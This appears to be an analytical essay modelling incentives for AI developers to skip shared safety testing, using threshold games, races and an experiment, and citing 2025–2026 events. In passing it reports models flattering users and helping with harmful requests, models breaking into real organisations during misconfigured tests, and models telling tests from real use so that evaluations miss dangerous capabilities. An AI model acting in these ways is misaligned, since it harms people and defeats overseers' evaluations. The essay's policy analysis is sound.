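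Overstating dangers may do less harm than understating them. In an example from Schelling, a radio announcer exaggerates the danger on the roads after a blizzard, and so many people stay at home that the roads are better than they would have been after an accurate warning. But Schelling adds that people may learn to discount such warnings. Developers that had caught an evaluator exaggerating would likewise have a reason to doubt its next warning.

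### Do small groups help AI developers?

The advice to build agreements in small groups depends on a failed group harming only its own members, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's model. This may not hold for AI developers, because a dangerous AI model released by one group could also harm everyone outside it.

Suppose there are ten developers, each with the usual saving of 1 and loss of 4. They could form one group in which six must comply, or two groups of five with three required to comply in each. The table compares the best symmetric equilibria.

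| | One group of ten | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| A failed group harms only itself | 36% chance of harm | 14% chance of harm in each group |
| A failed group harms all ten | 36% chance of harm | Harm is certain |

If each group suffers only from its own failure, dividing the developers helps, as LaCroix and Mohseni say. But if either group's failure harms everyone, a developer's choice changes the outcome only when exactly two others in its own group skip and the other group's tests hold. If all ten skip at the same rate, the chance of this is at most 24 per cent. A developer has a reason to comply only if the chance is at least 25 per cent, so skipping spreads from any starting point.

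The margin is narrow, since some compliance would survive in the two small groups if the loss were 4.2 instead of 4. But the chance of harm would still be 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the single group. In these cases, dividing the developers raises the chance of harm when the harm is shared.

Small groups could still help in ways the model leaves out. Five developers may find it easier than ten to agree on who will run the tests and to notice when someone fails to run them.

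The model's researchers also differ from AI developers. Each researcher can copy any of 99 others, and none gains when another group fails, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers, and one may benefit from a rival's delay. The model therefore seems better suited to studying how research norms spread across many laboratories than to studying shared testing among a few competing companies. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses, to be combined with evidence from experiments.

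### Developers that check the risk first

The risk is fixed in the models so far, but experience can change how dangerous something seems. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) argues that countries' perception of risk is unlikely to stay the same as their climate policies change. Developers might likewise come to see less need for shared tests if those tests prevented accidents for years.

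*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which the risk varies from one game to the next, with every value between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. Some players always cooperate and others always defect. Adaptive players pay a fee to learn the risk before each game and cooperate only if it is at least as high as their tolerance. An adaptive player with a tolerance of 20 per cent therefore cooperates in 80 per cent of games. An AI developer could behave similarly by studying the dangers of its own model before deciding whether to join a shared test.

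The model has 60 players in groups of six, and at least three members of a group must contribute a tenth of their endowment. Players again tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Zhou and colleagues start with equal numbers of each type and calculate how likely each type is to take over the population. If payoffs made no difference, each type's chance would be one in three. Adaptive players exceed that chance only if the fee is low and their tolerance is moderate, and they do best with a tolerance of about 50 per cent.

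This makes sense because a player with a 20 per cent chance of being pivotal gains by contributing a tenth of the endowment only if the risk is above 50 per cent.

But adaptive players succeed with a higher tolerance than is best for the group. Zhou and colleagues find that adaptive players raise cooperation most when both the fee and their tolerance are low. In simulations that included random changes of strategy, adaptive players raised cooperation when their tolerance was 20 per cent and lowered it when their tolerance was 60 or 80 per cent. When tolerance was high, a higher fee increased cooperation because it reduced the number of adaptive players, who were defecting in most games.

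Cheaper risk assessments could therefore lead to more skipping if developers are willing to tolerate large risks. The model also assumes that a player who pays the fee learns the exact risk. But a developer could underestimate the risk in its own assessment and skip tests it would have joined had it known the true risk.

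## How many skips shared safety testing can absorb

The running example assumes that shared testing still works without damage if it loses two of five developers, but fails if it loses three. Whether real testing works like this depends on who takes part and what the tests are for.

### Who tests whose models

AI companies still do much of the testing of their own models internally, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In June and early July 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so the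 other could see how the models themselves behaved.

All six models were already available to the public, so the exercise could reveal faults but could not stop a release. The same would be true of the agreement the two companies were negotiating in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that it would be legally binding and would give each company access to the other's commercial models, but neither could retain data from the tests. An exchange between two companies cannot absorb any skips, because it ends as soon as one withdraws.

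In some wider arrangements, developers share findings instead of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, lets its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This takes fewer resources than testing, but members can only pass on what somebody has already found. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

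Shared testing before release depends mainly on outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests many leading models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers also hire private contractors, and several developers use the same ones.

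Participation is mostly voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make some risk management practices legal requirements. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without access to the framework, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had skipped a test.

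### Two kinds of missing test

In the clearest documented skip, Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model for testing.

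The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, so saving time or money may have had little to do with the skipped tests. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reportedly withdrew the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

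The case shows a weakness in the earlier calculations, which assumed that developers decide independently. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of skipping. If their decisions are independent, three or more skip in about 0.9 per cent of cases. If all five respond the same way to a single government request, three or more skip in 10 per cent of cases. The number of skips can then jump from zero to five without any developer copying another.

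That did not happen here, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Missing one model evidently did not stop AISI's work, but nobody outside Anthropic can say what AISI would have found by testing it.

In other cases, the safety report is missing or late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the report that usually accompanies its major models, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, weeks later. A missing report doesn't prove that a developer skipped the tests, but other developers can't learn from the results until they are published.

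In Anthropic's tests that summer, for example, Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing than expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Safeguards outside the models, which Anthropic did not test, may have blocked many such requests in practice.

### Flaws that several models share

Developers use similar methods and data, so their models can have the same weaknesses. In the 2025 exercise, every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. More recently, Scale AI tested about 30 leading models on 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISSI, about knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. The models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark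 through CAISSI partnership*.

A developer that finds a shared flaw in one model can warn the others. Suppose each of the five developers can contribute one test, and each test has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. If m developers take part, the chance that every test misses the flaw is 0.7^m. The last column of the table shows how much each skip adds to a developer's expected loss if an undetected flaw causes every developer a loss of 4.

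| Skips | Chance of missing the flaw | Added by the latest skip | Added to each developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | – | – |
| 1 | 24% | 7 points | 0.29 |
| 2 | 34% | 10 points | 0.41 |
| 3 | 49% | 15 points | 0.59 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 points | 0.84 |
| 5 | 100% | 30 points | 1.20 |

There is no threshold here. The first skip does the least damage, and each later skip does about 43 per cent more than the one before. Even the first causes the five developers a combined loss of 1.44, more than the 1 it saves. If the public also stands to lose 100, the expected loss from the first skip is 8.6. A developer therefore cannot excuse its skip by claiming that no harm could follow unless two others also skipped.

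A developer may still skip, because its own expected loss is smaller than its saving unless the other four all skip. In equilibrium, four developers skip and one runs its test. The result resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that the volunteer misses the flaw 70 per cent of the time. If the developers thought a common flaw was only 50 per cent likely, the figures in the last column would halve and the fifth developer would skip too.

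The payoffs also discourage the kind of cascade described earlier. As more developers skip, the remaining tests become more valuable, so a developer that understands this has more reason to keep testing. It might still skip too if it took its rivals' absence as a sign that the tests were useless.

### When tests overlap

The assumption that the tests are independent makes a large difference. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its own research priorities, which suggests that the two companies' tests overlapped. But Anthropic's tests also covered less common topics, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every useful test scenario.

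Some flaws may escape every test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose that none of the five tests can find 40 per cent of common flaws, and that each test has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the others. A single test still finds 30 per cent of flaws on average, but additional tests now help much less.

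| Skips | Chance of missing the flaw if tests are independent | Chance if 40% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 42% |
| 1 | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 34% | 48% |
| 3 | 49% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

With invisible flaws, the first skip adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of missing the flaw, because the fifth test was contributing little. Even with full participation, far more flaws go undiscovered than in the independent case. A test unlike the others would contribute more than a fifth version of the same test, so skipping it would do more damage.

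Developers might also act on a flaw only after two tests have found it independently. Each test again has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that fewer than two tests find it is 53 per cent with no skips, 65 per cent with one, 78 per cent with two and 91 per cent with three. Each of these skips adds 12 or 13 percentage points, which is close to the linear (or additive) public good described earlier, in which every skip does the same harm.

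### Results that can be compared

Shared testing also lets buyers, governments and the developers themselves compare models. If five developers run the same test, their results allow ten comparisons between pairs of models. The first skip removes four of these, the second three, the third two and the fourth the last one. The first skip therefore does the most damage, unlike in the search for common flaws.

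The 2025 exercise offered few exact comparisons even though both companies took part. Anthropic knew its own models better than OpenAI's and had more access to them. It also could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed prompts developed by attacking particular OpenAI models, so a Claude model that resisted them might have had other weaknesses that those prompts did not expose. Both companies warned against reading their results as a precise ranking.

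Scale's chemistry questions are better suited to comparing models because every model gets the same ones. Thirty models form 435 pairs, and leaving one model out removes 29 of them, or about 7 per cent. In a group of five, leaving one out removes 40 per cent of the pairs. A shared test is therefore less damaged by one absence when many models take part.

Buyers might also treat a developer's absence from testing as a bad sign. The developer would then lose customers by skipping, which would offset some of what it saved. This works only if buyers know that the developer was free to take part. The lack of AISI results for Mythos 5.1 was weak evidence about that model's safety, because the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold its newest models.

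### Keeping evaluators in business

Shared testing is most likely to have a real threshold when it depends on an evaluator with large fixed costs. Such an evaluator must pay specialists and maintain secure computers however few models it tests. Suppose these costs are 60 a year and each of the five developers pays 20. The evaluator can lose two clients and still cover its costs. If a third leaves, its income falls to 40 and it closes, so T is 3, as in the running example.

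Not all real evaluators depend on developers for money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year from the US government, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A developer that skips testing would not directly reduce either amount. But if enough developers withheld their models, a government might see little reason to keep funding an institute that had no models to test.

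CAISSI's recent history also shows that an evaluator can lose much of its value gradually, without closing, and for reasons outside the game between developers. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. AP does not attribute these problems to developers skipping tests.

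A different problem for private evaluators is that AI companies can limit their access or stop using them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest. In the example, an evaluator with five clients can offend one of them and stay open even if that client leaves. After two skips it has three left, and any one of them could force it to close by leaving. It may therefore become too lenient after the second skip, even though it could cover its costs until the third.

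Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will expand their work with outside evaluators. This would bring evaluators more money and experience, but it could make them more dependent on two clients.

A closure may be hard to reverse. Once the specialists have found other jobs, three returning developers would need to pay for recruitment and new equipment as well as the usual running costs. A developer that skips one year and plans to return the next could find that the shared testing has closed.

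### One dangerous model

If only one model is dangerous, harm occurs when its developer skips testing, even if no one else does. The other four developers can all skip without causing harm. No value of T describes this situation, because the outcome depends on which developers skip rather than how many.

Economists call a public good a weakest-link good if its value depends on the smallest contribution. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an island on which each landowner builds part of a sea wall. A flood comes in at the lowest point, so building the rest of the wall higher doesn't help. Testing is a weakest-link good if any untested model might cause a disaster that affects everyone.

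Usually nobody knows in advance which model is dangerous. If each of the five is equally likely to be the dangerous one, each skip adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the dangerous model goes untested. If a test always catches that model, each skip adds 0.8 to every developer's expected loss. Skipping is then the dominant strategy, as it is when T could be any number from 1 to 5, so a weakest-link good can create the same incentives as an additive one.

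More than one model could be dangerous. If each model independently has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one dangerous model goes untested is 20 per cent after one skip, 36 per cent after two and 49 per cent after three. In this case the first skip adds the most risk, because later skips make no difference if a dangerous model has already gone untested.

Developers may not skip at random, because a company whose internal results look worrying has more reason to fear an outside test. Suppose exactly one of five developers skips, and the developer of the dangerous model is twice as likely to skip as each of the others. The chance that the dangerous model goes untested is then 33 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if all five were equally likely to skip.

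A test can miss a dangerous model. If it catches one only 30 per cent of the time, skipping the test raises the chance that the model reaches the public from 70 to 100 per cent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings.

De Zoete's reply about the missing Anthropic model is more convincing if the purpose of testing is to learn what the newest systems can generally do. AISI can learn that by testing a range of leading models, but those tests cannot show whether a particular untested model has a dangerous fault that the others lack.

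The table combines the examples for five equal developers. It assumes that exactly one model is dangerous.

| Skips | Chance of missing a common flaw | Comparisons lost | Evaluator | Chance that the dangerous model goes untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0 of 10 | Open | 0% |
| 1 | 24% | 4 of 10 | Open | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 7 of 10 | Open | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 9 of 10 | Closed | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 10 of 10 | Closed | 80% |
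| 5 | 100% | 10 of 10 | Closed | 100% |

A testing programme may serve all these purposes at once. Two skips leave the evaluator open but double the chance of missing a common flaw. A developer that checks only whether the evaluator will stay open could wrongly conclude that its skip does no harm.

The rows after the second skip may understate the chance of missing a common flaw. If the evaluator also runs the tests, its closure ends testing even for developers that still want to take part. The chance would then jump from 34 to 100 per cent at the third skip. When all the tests depend on one organisation, a harm that would otherwise grow gradually can have a threshold.

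### Developers of unequal size

So far the developers have contributed equally. Suppose instead that one large developer pays half of the evaluator's income of 100 and the other four pay 12.5 each. The evaluator still needs 60 to stay open.

| Developers that skip | Remaining income | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| One small developer | 87.5 | Open |
| Three small developers | 62.5 | Open |
| Four small developers | 50 | Closed |
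| The large developer | 50 | Closed |

The critical number of skips is one if the large developer skips and four if only small developers do. If one or three developers skipped, we couldn't tell whether the evaluator was in danger without knowing whether the large developer was among them.

The same problem affects the search for common flaws. Suppose the large developer runs four tests and each of the four small developers runs one, and each test has the usual 30 per cent chance of finding a given flaw. All eight tests miss the flaw about 6 per cent of the time. If one small developer skips, this rises to 8 per cent. If the large developer skips, it rises to 24 per cent, the same as if all four small developers skip.

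Whether the large developer has a reason to comply depends on how much it saves by leaving the evaluator. If it saves only 1, as the small developers do, it will stay when leaving would cost it 4. But if it pays the evaluator four times as much and so saves 4, it gains exactly as much as it loses by leaving and has no reason to stay.

A developer that paid at least 60 could keep the evaluator open by itself. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply Olson's term "privileged group" to actors with enough resources and incentives to provide a public good whatever others do. Their example is a powerful state, which they suggest might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit. They also warn that uncoordinated decisions by individual powers could intensify competition between them.

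If one large developer funded the evaluator alone, smaller developers could skip testing without forcing it to close. But the results would leave out their models, and the evaluator would depend entirely on a company whose models it tests. Public funding would avoid this dependence, though CAISSI's troubles show that it brings political risks.

### Tests that fail together

Full participation doesn't help much if the same mistake spoils every test. Several developers use the contractor Irregular for cybersecurity tests, and some of the 2026 incidents happened in tests run with it. In such tests, a model tries to break into simulated targets, so testers must keep it away from real ones. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

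Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a contractor's set-up has a fault that makes its tests miss every flaw. If all five developers use the same contractor, they all miss a shared flaw about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent if the set-up always works. If each uses a different contractor with the same risk of a fault, the figure is 21 per cent. The difference grows with the number of tests. With ten developers, the single contractor misses the flaw in every test 13 per cent of the time, while ten separate contractors all miss it 4 per cent of the time.

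But dividing the work among several evaluators also divides the funding. In the earlier example, the five developers pay 100 in total and one evaluator needs 60. Two evaluators with the same fixed costs would need 120, so at least one would have to close unless somebody paid more. A single evaluator is easier to keep in business, though several are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Tests can also cause harm. Mint reports that the systems advanced models targeted during testing included an Australian government website. Skipping a test could therefore, in principle, prevent an accident. But in the example with independent tests, running the fifth test costs 1 and reduces the expected loss to developers and the public by 8.6, so it is worth running unless it has more than about a 6 per cent chance of causing an accident as bad as the flaw.

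Better containment would reduce this risk without reducing the number of tests. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that an AI agent is under control before it resumes work, and notify the government. If several developers use the same contractor, each would also need to hear about errors in the others' tests.

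### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how many skips any of these testing arrangements can absorb. The 30 per cent detection rate and the evaluator's costs of 60 are assumptions. The known budgets of CAISSI and AISI do not show the smallest budget on which either could do useful work. AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows only that an institute can continue after missing one model.

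Researchers could measure some of the missing quantities by planting a hidden flaw in a model and asking several teams to look for it. Repeating this with different flaws would show how often each team succeeds and how much their findings overlap. Overlap matters because two teams that always find the same flaws are no better than one. The results might not apply to flaws that arise by accident, and they could soon be out of date. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

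An evaluator's financial threshold would be easier to establish, since a private evaluator could work out from its accounts how many clients it needs. If it published that number, developers would know when another departure would be dangerous. Each remaining client would also know how much pressure it could put on the evaluator by threatening to leave.

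## When skipping wins ground on rivals

In the running example, a developer that skips saves 1 whatever its rivals do. That assumption is reasonable if skipping saves only staff time. But skipping also brings the release forward, and the value of an early release depends on how many rivals are still testing. A developer may win most of the customers if it skips alone, but it gains no lead if everyone skips.

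Let s(k) be a developer's gain from skipping when k others skip, before counting the harm. A developer that knows how many others will skip has a reason to comply only if it is pivotal and

s(T − 1) ≤ L.

A developer that doesn't know has to weigh every possible number of skips. It does better on average by complying if

L × P(exactly T − 1 others skip) ≥ s(0) × P(0 others skip) + s(1) × P(1 other skips) + … + s(n − 1) × P(n − 1 others skip).

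A developer gains by skipping in every case, but its skipping brings a loss only when it is the third to skip. The chance of being the only one to skip can therefore tempt a developer that would never knowingly be the third.

Suppose the five developers also compete for a market worth V, which goes to whoever releases first. If all comply, each gets a fifth of it. If some skip, they split it and the rest get nothing. The table shows a developer's gain from skipping, minus the loss of 4 where that developer is pivotal.

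| Others that skip | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market at stake | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Market worth 6 | 5.8 | 4 | −1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Market worth 12 | 10.6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |

With a market worth 6, it is still an equilibrium for two developers to skip, but the three that comply now get nothing, instead of the 1.2 each they would get under full compliance. Once the market is worth more than 9, even a pivotal developer gains by skipping, and the threshold game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

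When developers cannot agree on who skips, harm arises at a much lower market value. If they all skip with the same probability, universal skipping is the only symmetric equilibrium once the market is worth more than about 1.4.

These figures depend on the winners taking the whole market. If the developers divided the market in proportion to their speed, and skipping made a developer 1.5 times as fast, the market would have to be worth about 47 before a pivotal developer gained by skipping. Askell and her coauthors cite research in which late entrants often do better than early ones, so a short lead may give little advantage.

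The prospect of winning market share weakens the threshold's deterrent effect most when a developer can cause the harm and still gain that share. If the harm destroyed the market, a third developer that skipped would gain nothing from it, so two skips would remain an equilibrium however large the market was.

### A race for one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues developed a version in which teams can copy each other's approach to safety. Each team must complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe team takes one step per round, and its precautions reduce its payoff by c. An unsafe team takes v steps per round without that reduction.

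In every round, the teams share a benefit b from their intermediate products in proportion to their speed. If m of the n teams are safe, each safe team receives

b / (m + v(n − m)) − c

and each unsafe team receives

v × b / (m + v(n − m)).

The team that finishes first also wins a prize, which is split equally if teams tie. But an unsafe team has probability p of losing everything it has earned. The full model also allows for monitoring, so an unsafe team may be caught and lose its benefit for that round.

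With five teams, b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, each team loses 0.2 a round if all are safe, and a team that is unsafe alone earns about 1.1 a round. These sums hardly matter next to the prize, which is 10,000 in a race that takes safe teams 100 rounds. If all five are safe, each wins 2,000, or 20 per round. If all are unsafe, they finish in about 67 rounds, so the same 2,000 is worth 30 per round, or 30 × (1 − p) after allowing for the risk. Safety is therefore better for the group if p exceeds one-third, or in general if

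p > 1 − 1/v.

A team that is unsafe while the other four are safe takes the whole prize, worth 150 × (1 − p) per round. It gains from this unless p exceeds about 87 per cent. Once any team is unsafe, a safe team has no chance of the prize. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 33 and 87 per cent. When p is above 87 per cent, the race is closer to a stag hunt, because universal safety is also an equilibrium.

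Han and colleagues do not assume that teams find the best equilibrium. In their model, teams from a large population race each other and tend to copy whichever approach has earned more. Safe behaviour is more likely to spread through an unsafe population than the reverse if

p > 1 − 1/(n × H × v),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The table gives the resulting limits for v = 1.5. The middle column follows from their payoffs, though they do not calculate it themselves.

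| Teams | Safety is better for the group above | Universal safety is an equilibrium above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

The "dilemma zone" is their name for the range in which safety would be better but does not spread. With five teams, it runs from 33 to 94 per cent. Above it is a compliance zone, where teams become safe without regulation. Below it is an innovation zone, where speed is better for the group and is also what the teams choose. The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams because a safe team can expect a smaller share of the prize and can lose it to a single unsafe rival.

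The innovation zone depends on how payoffs are counted. If the teams cared about the total prize rather than the prize per round, they would gain almost nothing by hurrying together, since they would split the same 10,000 at greater risk. The calculation also leaves out the public, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the teams' average payoff. In the running example, the public loses 100 when the harm occurs, and counting a loss on that scale would make the innovation zone much smaller.

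This omission matters even more in their second case, a race so long that the benefits of each round outweigh the final prize. Speed then hardly affects the outcome. With two teams and no monitoring, both are better off being unsafe until the risk reaches 50 per cent. But teams that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move prevail over unsafe ones once the risk passes 25 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent. That would be hard to defend if outsiders bore part of the loss.

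This model has no threshold, because each unsafe team runs its own risk. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out some or all of what the safe teams have earned. In the race for a large prize, the limits did not change, because a safe team that has been overtaken has little left to lose. A harm like L in the running example would be different, because it would leave even an overtaken team worse off than before.

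### When one builder is enough for disaster

The stakes are far higher in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, follows the usual practice of calling the problem a prisoner's dilemma. The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disagrees. The post accepts that building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma. If weapons cost 1 and let their owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, each side should build them whatever the other does. But an AI developer that builds superintelligence may also destroy itself.

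In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If at least one builds, the winner loses control of its system with probability p, and both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out on average.

| | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
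|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Build | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

Against a side that builds, building is always better, because the danger is there anyway and pausing only guarantees defeat. Against a side that pauses, building is better only if (1 − p)W exceeds pD. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma at low values of p and becomes a stag hunt once

p > W / (W + D).

The crossover is at 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 per cent if the two are equally large. In the terms of the running example, this is a game with T = 1 in which the gain from defecting alone is (1 − p)W and the expected loss is pD.

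Much of the difference from Han's race comes from D. In Han's race, a team that suffers a setback loses its winnings and ends up about where it would have been if it had lost the race, so only a very high risk deters teams from gambling.

The author notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only that it isn't zero. The post concludes that an agreement to pause is feasible in game-theoretic terms. That may be too quick. At the crossover itself, a side should pause only if it is certain that the other will. More generally, it should pause if its confidence in the other side exceeds

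(1 − p)W / (pD).

| Chance of disaster, with D = 9W | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

The size of the loss from coming second does not affect the crossover, because nobody can lose a race against a side that has paused. But it does affect how much trust a pause requires. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the trust required rises from 44 to 62 per cent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. So people who fear a rival's victory are right to think that this prospect makes an agreement harder.

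The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one puts p at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will build regardless, and the second will build too if it knows this. An agreement among five developers would require each to put p above its own crossover and to trust all four others. A developer that is 90 per cent sure of each rival, independently, can be only 66 per cent sure that all four will pause.

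Some readers questioned the assumption that D is much larger than W. One commented that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to escape ageing and death, so the value of winning would nearly match the harm of a disaster. The author replied that government leaders are probably not thinking this way, though the heads of AI companies may be. If W were three times D, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of disaster reached 75 per cent.

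The model also assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one. The same assumption makes Conitzer's model of recursive self-improvement a stag hunt. If racing made each side more careless, pausing could be better even against a rival that builds. With D = 9W and a 12 per cent chance of disaster from a single builder, pausing is better once a race raises that chance above about 22 per cent. Conitzer makes a similar point in the comments, saying that both sides pausing might be the only equilibrium if the loser's system could also cause a disaster.

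Even where the race is a stag hunt, each side needs a way to know that the other has really paused. The author calls verification and assurance the hard part. A developer's beliefs about its rivals would then matter as much as its beliefs about the technology. In an experiment with a similar race, players paid close attention to what their rival had just done.

### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 338 remained in the main analysis. Each player ran a company and raced one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.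 The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is therefore better once p exceeds about 13 per cent. The table shows what the first player expects in each pairing and the share of people's choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

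| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player who had to choose one approach for the whole race would face a stag hunt. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three versions falls in that range.

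Always playing safe is also vulnerable because players could change their approach during the race. A player could beat an always-safe rival by half a step with just one unsafe round. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent and nine rounds, that player would have a setback risk of only 10 per cent. Domingos and Han find that always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once they include strategies that copy the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among their four strategies is to start safely and then copy the rival.

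Contrary to the main prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference to how often people chose unsafe development. People chose it somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 per cent, but Domingos and Han added that version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. The three versions did not differ significantly in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk. How much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

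The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had made one. This is consistent with people following each other into skipping, although Domingos and Han caution that such associations don't prove one choice caused the next.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were further behind chose unsafe development more often if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this was only just statistically significant in one of the two full regressions and not significant in the other. If a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but this experiment gives stronger evidence that they respond to a rival's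 recklessness.

### Language models in the same race

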